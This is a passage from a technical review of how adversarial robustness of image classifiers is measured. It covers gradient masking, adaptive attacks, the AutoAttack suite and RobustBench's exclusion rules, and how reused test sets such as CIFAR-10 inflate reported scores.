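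Defensive distillation, an early defense, had this effect. Its developers trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then trained a second network of the same size with the same division, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. They removed the division after training, but the second network had learned to compensate for it, so its logits were now about T times too large. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an average total logit size of 482 with T = 100, against 5.8 for an ordinary network.

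In the developers' tests on handwritten digits, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner put the division back into the attack, made two smaller changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they used a loss on the logits and succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image they tried. They could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks even with the division restored. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes an improved version of the defense and accepts that the original destroyed the gradients that attacks need and did not reduce the model's error.

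The same fault has reappeared in later defenses. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every color value until they rescaled the logits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defense where the attack had to multiply the logits by 10 to get a stronger gradient. A loss on the logit difference can also fail if someone makes the logits extremely small, so Croce and Hein divide that difference by another logit difference, which cancels any scaling. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, showed that rounding can distort gradients even when it doesn't reduce them to zero. They rescaled each image's logits according to the gap between the two highest, and their attack was stronger than those using the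 earlier losses.

### Training on a one-step attack

Masking can also arise in training, without any component that hides the gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a model trained on one-step adversarial examples can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by changing so that the gradient at each image points in a direction useless to the attack. In the second case, the training attack produces harmless examples, which the model easily labels correctly.

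Tramèr and colleagues examined an ImageNet model trained on a one-step attack. Its gradients had an average norm of 0.17, against 0.10 for an ordinary model, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in the wrong direction. The researchers compared the changes made by a one-step and a multi-step attack, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 on the ordinary model and only 0.02 on the trained one.

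A one-step attack with full access to the defended model caused errors on 26.6% of images. Adversarial examples made for a different, undefended model caused it to make errors on 36.3%, so attackers did better without using the defended model's own gradient. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient restores much of the attack's strength, because the gradient is misleading only in a small region around each image. Taking many steps also works.

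This is the mechanism behind catastrophic overfitting, and random starts can also help during training. Wong and colleagues found that training with FGSM from a random starting point raised a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44%. When they also doubled the step size to 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods, still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle.

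### Why new images would not have exposed these failures

All these failures contribute to the attack term, which testing on new images does not change. Large logits, for example, remove the gradient for every image that the model labels confidently, whether or not the image is new. PixelDefend would still have scored about 75% if its original tests had used new CIFAR-10 images.

Catastrophic overfitting is direct evidence for this view. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's model collapsed, its accuracy under FGSM jumped on the test images as well as the training images. A model that had only memorized its training data would not have improved on images it had never trained on, so they describe the problem as overfitting to the weak attack, not to the training data.

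The 2018 teams used the existing public test sets and changed only the attack, so a change of images can't explain their results. Chance in the choice of images can't explain them either. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images because the attack took so much computation, but the 65-point fall they found is much larger than the standard error for a sample that size, which is about 4 points for a score of 75% and 3 points for a score of 10%.

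### Whether the broken defenses are typical

Attackers tend to choose defenses that they expect to break, so dramatic failures may not be typical of defenses in general. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged choosing defenses this way. All four defenses they suspected collapsed and the one they did not suspect held up, which supports their judgment but doesn't show how common masking is.

The survey by Athalye and colleagues is better evidence because they took every paper that met their criteria, but it covers only nine papers from one conference in one year. If these were a random sample of all defenses, a result of seven out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 40% to 97%. But conference papers are not a random sample. Reviewers may favor high scores, and masking is an easy way to get one.

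Croce and Hein later tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with an automated set of attacks. Nearly all the models scored lower than their developers had reported, and 13 of them, about a quarter, scored more than 10 points lower. The true drops may be larger, because the automated attacks may also have missed adversarial examples. Most defenses have never been tested independently. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

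The objection is therefore right about the average, and PixelDefend's loss of 65 points is no reason to subtract 65 points from a new defense's score. But the case against trusting scores doesn't depend on the average, because neither the average nor a score of 75% shows whether a particular new defense masks its gradients. Ranking defenses by score makes the problem worse. Defenses with a large attack term tend to rise to the top, just as the highest-scoring of 100 equally good models tends to be one that was lucky with the test images. Luck in that example was worth about 1.2 points, whereas the denoiser gained 75 points from a weak attack.

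### Adaptive attacks and the 2019 guidelines

Both teams favor attacking each defense with a method that takes its design into account. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. They compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If developers change the defense afterwards, they need a new attack, just as someone who tunes a model on its test images needs new images. The comparison is limited, though, because how closely an adaptive attack estimates the true robust accuracy depends on the attacker's skill.

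Uesato and colleagues give the example of a detector that used a generative model to flag unlikely images. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an ordinary PGD attack, with false alarms on 1% of normal images. They then added a second term to the attack's loss, so that PGD searched for changes that fooled the classifier and also made the image look likely. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the new examples.

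In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as the most important part of any defense paper. They write that testing only with existing attacks is "of very limited utility" because researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defenses. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, they assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except easily replaced secrets, such as random numbers drawn for each image. They say developers should stop defending their idea once it is complete and try as hard as they can to break it.

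Much of their advice is about how to tell whether an attack is working. Several results would be impossible if the attack found every adversarial example, so seeing one of them indicates that something is blocking the search. Athalye and colleagues list most of the same signs.

| Warning sign | Why a working attack would not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack can reach every image that the one-step attack can |
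| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | Full access includes everything the other attacker can do |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack failed | The gradient attack should have found an adversarial example there |
| A larger limit does not increase the success rate | Every change within the old limit is still allowed |
| Accuracy stays above chance when the limit is very large | If every color value may move by half its range, any image can become plain gray |

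Some of these signs were already visible in the original papers. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% against an attack with full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for another model. An attack on Defense-GAN that could change the image without limit succeeded at most 30% of the time, when it should have succeeded every time.

The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence, as is an attack that appears to run smoothly. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small classifiers of clothing images. Adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracy had much the same rise in average loss and similarly stable gradients.

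Carlini and colleagues also recommend the following:

- Use attacks that differ from each other and from the attack used in training. A defense trained on one attack may be tuned to it, even if that attack was previously the strongest available.
- Double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries.
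- Try every new attack on a model that is known to be vulnerable, in case the attack itself doesn't work.
- Count an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all the attacks on it. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 60, each leaves 60% accuracy, but the model withstands both on only 40%.
- Release the code and the trained model so that others can repeat the test.

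They warn against treating the list as a standard to pass, because a useless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, does not satisfy them all. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) calls for the same approach to defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. There, too, simple changes to the attack recovered substantially more private information.

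The main difficulty is that someone has to design the attack. Developers have little incentive to break their own defense, and their adaptive attacks can be too weak, as other researchers found when they re-examined thirteen defenses in 2020. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines reported inflated scores. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that runs without manual tuning for each new defense.

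## The view that a strong fixed set of attacks is enough for comparing models

Croce and Hein built such a test, AutoAttack, and published it in 2020. It is a fixed attack suite, meaning a standard set of attacks that evaluators run unchanged on every defense. Users choose no settings, so developers cannot weaken the attack on their own defense by, for example, picking a poor step size.

The main benefit of a fixed set of attacks is that it makes scores comparable. The published robust accuracies of two CIFAR-10 models were 68.7% and 62.5% at the 8/255 limit, but each team had chosen its own attack. Under AutoAttack, the first model scored 36.5% and the second 59.5%, so the published scores had ranked them in the wrong order.

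Adaptive attacks cannot easily provide this kind of comparison. In their RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues describe them as very useful but time-consuming and, by definition, not standardized. An earlier website, RobustML, listed defenses and relied on outside researchers to attack them. Croce and colleagues report that researchers did so too rarely to keep the list up to date in a field that already had more than 3,000 papers.

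Croce and Hein recommend their suite as the "minimal test" for a new defense and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that the loss in ordinary PGD usually stops rising after a few steps, so running it longer does not make up for a poorly chosen step size.

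Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also does so if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ε = 8/255, the step size can therefore fall from 16/255 to 1/255 by step 70.

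AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two losses, the cross-entropy and the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR). DLR is the loss that Croce and Hein designed for models with very large or very small logits:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_other is the highest logit of any wrong class. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

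Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than automating the step size did. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful version of PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

The suite's DLR attack targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. It often finds adversarial examples that an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, misses. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

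FAB, the third attack, also uses gradients, but it searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It succeeds if that change is within the limit. Croce and Hein included it partly because it had worked on some models with gradient masking.

The last attack, Square Attack, uses only the model's class scores and no gradients, so a zero or misleading gradient doesn't affect it. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

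As the 2019 guidelines recommend, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The suite runs the attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, which saves computation without changing the result.

The table shows how each attack performed alone on the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested. The last column gives the largest difference in robust accuracy between each attack and the best of the four on the same model.

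| Attack | Models on which it gave a lower score than the developers reported | Largest shortfall against the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 45 | less than 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

Each attack does badly on some models. On one model, Auto-PGD left 89.5% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On another, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Combining attacks also helps when they are about equally strong. One model's accuracy was 33.6% under the DLR attack and 31.2% under FAB, but only 29.4% under the full suite.

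These examples also show why the suite doesn't average its results. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for reporting averages over several attacks. Averaging the two Auto-PGD results above would give the first model a score of about 45%, even though one of the attacks succeeded on every image.

### Re-evaluating published defenses

On 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the developers had reported. The median drop was about 4 points. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The one exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

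Croce and Hein also obtained nine results for defenses that make random choices, using a version of the suite that averages each gradient over 20 random draws. All nine scores were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Differences in the attacks may not explain all of the small drops. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models because they could not get the originals. Neither could plausibly explain a drop of 30 points.

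For comparing models, changes in the ranking matter more than the size of the drops in score. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. Of the five with the highest reported scores, four scored lower in these tests than the adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues had released years earlier, which scored 44.0%. A researcher who relied on the published scores would have chosen mostly the wrong methods to build on.

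For one network that classifies handwritten digits, AutoAttack's result can be compared with a mathematical proof that the network withstands every allowed change on at least 93.32% of the test images. AutoAttack found no successful attack on 93.96% of the images, so its estimate of robustness was at most 0.64 percentage points too high. However, the developers trained this network specifically to make such proofs possible, so the small gap is weak evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy on defenses that mask their gradients.

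### The models that RobustBench excludes

A fixed test creates a new risk, because developers can fit their defenses to it, deliberately or not. Croce and colleagues were aware of this when they made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench. Their first safeguard is to refuse three kinds of models on which the suite is unreliable:

- **Models with zero gradients**, such as those that round color values. Attacks without gradients are weaker substitutes for gradient attacks, and BPDA is hard to standardize because someone has to choose a suitable replacement function for each defense.
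- **Models that make random choices.** Averaging over random draws often works but is not always sufficient. The model may also give the same image different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- **Models that run an optimization loop on each image before classifying it.** Gradients are hard to compute through such a loop, as with PixelDefend, and attacks on these defenses usually need a loss designed by hand.

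These rules would have excluded six of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients, and the seventh was a detector rather than a classifier.

Because of these exclusions, the leaderboard could omit a robust defense. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that the rules may bias the ranking. They considered a reliable score more important than accepting every kind of defense, and they promise to relax the rules if someone develops a standard test for the excluded models.

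Developers who submit a model must have a public paper and share the trained network with the organizers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The organizers accept scores from the developers' own AutoAttack runs only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

### Outside attacks and the warning flag

RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest score after AutoAttack and any outside evaluation. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in 2021, an additional attack run by the models' developers lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This suggests that attacks similar to AutoAttack would lower the scores of these adversarially trained models only slightly further. The result is less informative about other kinds of attack.

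A third safeguard came from the model on which FAB had broken no images. It uses a defense called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger step.

The developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Accuracy was 40.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 32.3% under Auto-PGD with DLR, 20.4% under Square Attack, and 18.5% under the full suite. Croce and Hein suspected that even 18.5% was too high. They gave Square Attack ten random starts and twice as many queries, and accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and colleagues later used 30 random starts and measured 7.4%.

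AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was therefore at least 11 points too high. This hardly matters for a ranking, because 18.5% is already far below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. But as an estimate of how often the model withstands an attacker, 18.5% is more than twice the correct figure.

In this case, an attack without access to the model's gradients beat attacks that had it, which the 2019 guidelines list as a warning sign. Croce and colleagues turned this into an automatic check. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 additional images. The k-winners-take-all model, for which the drop was over 10 points, was the only flagged entry on the leaderboard in 2021.

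The check works only when Square Attack succeeds. A defense that stopped all four attacks would receive a high score and no warning, so the leaderboard still needs outside attacks.

### Attacks fitted to standard defenses

An attack can also overfit to particular defenses if researchers tune it on them. Croce and colleagues point out that designers of new attacks commonly test them on the same two sets of adversarially trained models, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from another team. They warn that after so many evaluations, some attacks may already overfit to those defenses.

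This could happen through ordinary development, when a designer tries many step sizes, losses and starting points and keeps the combination that makes the model misclassify the most images. Some of those choices will suit only the models or test images used in development. In 2021, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues led the second-best by 0.03 percentage points, and the second-best led the third by 0.04. On 10,000 test images, these leads are three and four images, so they could easily be due to luck.

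An attack overfitted to the standard models may miss far more adversarial examples on a new defense than its results on those models suggest, which would inflate the new defense's score. Overfitting does not make the standard models' own scores too low, because every adversarial example the attack finds is real.

Croce and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it. Their remedy is the Model Zoo, a public collection of more than 80 trained models on which designers can test an attack. The collection is less varied than its size suggests. In 2021 all its networks were variants of two related designs, and the best of them used adversarial training, so an attack tuned on the whole collection could still overfit to adversarially trained models.

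AutoAttack's designers had little room for such tuning because they used the same settings for every dataset, model and perturbation limit. They did choose the targeted versions of two attacks after comparing results on many of the models in their main evaluation, but they made only a few such choices, so the selection effect is probably small.

### Criticism of the perturbation limit

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue instead that AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector can recognize the altered images. They also doubt that results on small images carry over to larger ones.

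To test the first point, they attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and trained detectors on frequency patterns in either the images or the network's internal values. AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image, but the better type of detector missed at most 0.33% of the altered images. It missed between 41% and 53% of the images altered by two other attacks, which look for small changes rather than using the full amount allowed.

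AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, however, because RobustBench's threat model does not include a detector. An attacker who knew about a detector would adapt, as Uesato and colleagues did when they defeated one by adding a term to the attack's loss. The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues is therefore an argument about which threat model to use. It does not show that AutoAttack's scores are wrong under RobustBench's threat model. Croce and colleagues agree that a good result on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use.

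### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2026

In May 2026, the documentation by Croce and colleagues still listed the same three exclusions and invited outside attacks, especially on flagged models. It listed 75 defended CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, slightly fewer than the full leaderboard. The highest robust accuracy was 73.7%, up from 66.6% in 2021, and the model that reached it labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 models on the list came from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best recent work.

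Researchers are still improving the suite. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents an untargeted version of Auto-PGD that needs less computation than the targeted version, which aims at one class at a time, but is almost as effective.

Papers also still use AutoAttack as their main measure. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, describe it as the common choice for deterministic CIFAR models. Their model is a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states, so they used AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses. The model kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. This is higher than any score on RobustBench, but RobustBench's rule against randomness would exclude the model.

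Habibi and colleagues looked for signs of gradient masking. Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8%, so it was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are useful. But adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network reduced their model's accuracy to 70.6%. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples for about 6% of the images, even though it had full access to the model. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the score further.

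## How much reused test images have inflated scores

In the worst case, adaptive reuse of a test set can inflate scores by tens of percentage points. Researchers can check a benchmark for this by collecting new images the way its creators did and running published models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and for ImageNet a year later. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the best models, which had usually come after the most rounds of selection on the old images, tended to lose the least.

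### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues went back to this collection to build a new test set. They looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. Without this step, the new set could easily have had a different mix of subjects, such as fewer stealth bombers, since "stealth_bomber" is the most common keyword in the airplane class.

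One of the researchers then took the role of the students who had labeled the original images and picked about 9,000 candidates. A second removed the unclear ones. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates of the old images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. Other researchers now use the set, called CIFAR-10.1.

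All 30 models in the 2018 study lost accuracy. Widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because a score of 90% on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of only about ±1.3 points. Retuning training hyperparameters such as the learning rate recovered only about 0.6 points.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, as ImageNet's creators had done. They also tested more CIFAR-10 models, including a newer one that lost only 3 points.

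| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss of accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Model with the highest original score | 98.4% → 95.5% | 82.9% → 72.2% |
| Slope of new accuracy against old | 1.69 | 1.11 |
| 95% confidence interval for the slope | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.07 to 1.19 |

### Why a slope above 1 suggests harder images

The slope is the number of points models gain on the new images for each point they gain on the old ones. Suppose an early model scores 93% on the old test set and a later one scores 97%. If half of that 4-point lead came from selection on the old images, the lead on new images from the same population would be 2 points, and the slope would be 0.5. But on CIFAR-10, a 4-point lead on the old images became a lead of nearly 7 points on the new ones.

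A test set with more hard images produces this pattern. Suppose both models correctly label all the easy images, which make up 90% of the old set. On the other 10%, the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 70% of the time, so their scores are 93% and 97%. If hard images make up 17% of the new set, the scores fall to 88.1% and 94.9%. The stronger model's lead grows from 4 to 6.8 points because the new set has more of the hard images, the only ones on which the models differ.

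This example reproduces the slope but not the whole loss. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 results puts the two models at 84.5% and 91.2%, both nearly 4 points lower than in the example. Some images that are difficult for every model could account for the rest of the loss. Reuse could too, if it had inflated every model's old score by about the same amount, because a constant loss does not change the slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Doing so would probably require new images drawn at random from exactly the same population as the originals.

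They did show that small differences in how people choose images can cause losses this large. At least ten workers judged each ImageNet candidate, and the researchers recorded the share who selected it. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabeled images. Compared with the original test set, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on the images that workers had selected most often and 11.8 points lower on a set matched to the original images' selection rates. The choice among correctly labeled images therefore changed the average score by about 14 points.

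The experiment does not show why the matched set was harder. Workers selected the matched set's images 73% of the time on average and the original images 71% of the time, so by this measure the matched set should have been slightly easier.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid much of this difficulty when organizers split the hidden test data at random, because the public and private parts then come from the same population. Roelofs and colleagues published a meta-analysis of many such competitions in 2019. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert summarize the result in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* as little overfitting and no change in how models rank.

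Blum and Hardt had earlier examined a competition to predict the quality of photographs, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test examples. Among nearly 1,800 submissions, the 50 with the best private scores did slightly worse on the public examples, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt think the public examples happened to include a larger share of hard ones. Choosing the 50 by private score also favors submissions that were lucky on the private examples, so the comparison could hide a small amount of overfitting.

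Some competitors overfit. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons in physics data, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The winner stayed first when the organizers resampled the test data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the platform, reports large average differences between public and private scores in several competitions and treats them as a sign of overfitting. The public and private data could also differ if the organizers did not split them at random, which could produce the same gap.

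### Models that make the same errors

Reuse does less harm than the worst-case theory allows, partly because models tend to fail on the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, defining similarity as the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. The average was 0.85, compared with 0.62 expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

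For two equally accurate models, similarity determines the correlation ρ between their results:

ρ = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the measured similarity and s₀ is the similarity expected from independent errors. With the average ImageNet values, ρ is 1 − 0.15/0.38, or about 0.6. This correlation would reduce the 1.2-point excess in the earlier best-of-100 example to about 0.8 points.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models a test set can reliably evaluate. For models chosen in advance, the usual union bound guarantees that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model and the models' errors on the others are independent, it rises to about 100 million. Real models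 do not fit this assumption exactly, but their errors on the harder images are correlated, which probably makes the true number higher still.

They found similar agreement on CIFAR-10, including among models chosen adaptively by an architecture search they ran, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to decide which network designs to try next. Twenty randomly selected designs from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 93.8% similarity if their errors were independent. The test set could support about ten times as many models like these as the union bound suggests.

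Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues expect that other factors also help, such as ImageNet's many classes and researchers' habit of building only on clear improvements, as in the Ladder.

### Looking for overfitting without new images

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid the problem of harder images by using only the original test set. Their adversarial examples are slightly shifted copies of the test images, and their aim is to check a model's ordinary error rate, not its robustness. The method has three steps:

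1. If the model labels an image correctly, try shifting the image by up to five pixels in each direction. If any shift causes an error, keep the one that gives the most confident error. Leave images that the model already gets wrong unchanged.
2. Give each misclassified image a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighboring images that the first step would have turned into it.
3. Add up the weights, divide by the number of test images, and compare the result with the ordinary error rate.

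The weights compensate for the errors that the search adds. If the model is independent of the test images, the weighted and ordinary error rates are equal on average. If selecting the model on the test images has made the ordinary error rate too low, the weighted rate should be less affected, because it also depends on shifted images that nobody used to choose the model. A large difference between the two rates is therefore evidence of overfitting.

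As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the method to a network called VGG16 and the 1.27 million ImageNet images used to train it. The method detected the dependence with more than 99.999% confidence. It detected no dependence on the test set, where the p-value was 0.96. They also retrained a second network 120 times to make the method more sensitive, and got a p-value of 1.

These negative results are weak evidence, because the method also failed to detect overfitting on samples of training images about as large as the test set, although the network had certainly learned from those images. The researchers cannot use this version on CIFAR-10, because the method assumes that a shifted image is as typical of the dataset as the original, and CIFAR-10's objects are mostly centered.

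### The 2026 tuning experiment

A more direct approach is to tune models on test data deliberately and measure the effect. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models for such an experiment, published in October 2026. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small digit dataset), and three language tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

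On each dataset, they tested eight network designs in 30 separate runs. For every CIFAR-10 run, they pooled all 60,000 images and drew a random training set with replacement. They split the remaining images into a validation set and a test set of about 11,000 each. They then trained 30 models with random hyperparameters and seeds, and selected the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The gap is the difference between these two models' test scores.

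The average gap between the two winners' test scores is the average amount by which selection inflates the test winner's score. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same images, so the models they select are equally good on average. The validation winner's test score is also unbiased, because the test images were not used to choose that model.

| Dataset | Test examples per run | Average gap, by network design (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gap |
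|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 26% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

On CIFAR-10, the average gap was about 0.12 points, roughly half the variation from repeating the whole procedure with new random splits, hyperparameters and seeds. Nearly half of the runs had no gap, almost always because both rules picked the same model. The gaps were larger on the datasets with smaller test sets, as the theory predicts.

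Fregonara and colleagues describe the inflation as statistically significant for all 40 combinations of dataset and network design, but this is little evidence of its size. The gap is never negative, because the test winner cannot score below the validation winner on the test set, so their measure reaches significance once the two rules disagree often enough.

Tuning on the test set hardly affected the rankings. The order of the eight designs was the same under both rules on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, and on each of the other two tasks, only two adjacent designs swapped places. Even two CIFAR-10 designs only 0.03 points apart kept their order, because selection had raised their scores by nearly the same amount. But these rankings use averages over 30 runs. A leaderboard usually has one score per model, so random variation between runs could easily reverse such a close pair, whichever set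 the developers used for tuning. A team that tunes on the test set also gains an advantage over one that does not.

Fregonara and colleagues also retested the selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1. The validation winners averaged 86.16% and the test winners 86.12%, so the test winners' advantage had disappeared. Selecting models directly on CIFAR-10.1 raised the average to 86.55%. This gain of about 0.4 points is larger than the original gap because chance affects scores more on CIFAR-10.1. It has fewer images and models make more errors on it, so the standard error of a score is more than three times as large.

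The experiment probably understates how much determined developers could inflate their scores. It tried only 30 models per search, and a random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. With 100 models on MNIST-1D and larger validation and test sets, about half the runs still had no gap, but the search was still random. Each gap also reflects only one search, whereas many teams have used CIFAR-10's test set for years. Results on Recht and colleagues' new test sets do reflect that long history, but they cannot separate a constant inflation of scores from the effect of harder images.

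### Choosing checkpoints of adversarially trained models

All these measurements are of accuracy on images without an attack. A literature search found no equivalent of the 2026 experiment for robust accuracy, so its inflation can only be estimated indirectly. The computing time required may be one reason. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to run AutoAttack on a single large CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, testing the 7,200 models in the CIFAR-10 part of the 2026 experiment would take about 85,000 hours, compared with about 8,000 for all the training and testing in that experiment. A weaker attack, such as a short PGD run, would take much less time and could still be used to measure the effect of selection, since this inflation comes from the images.

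The closest result comes from Rice and colleagues, who compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and trained a network adversarially on the rest. The checkpoint chosen using the validation images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, and the one chosen using the test set had 53.3%.

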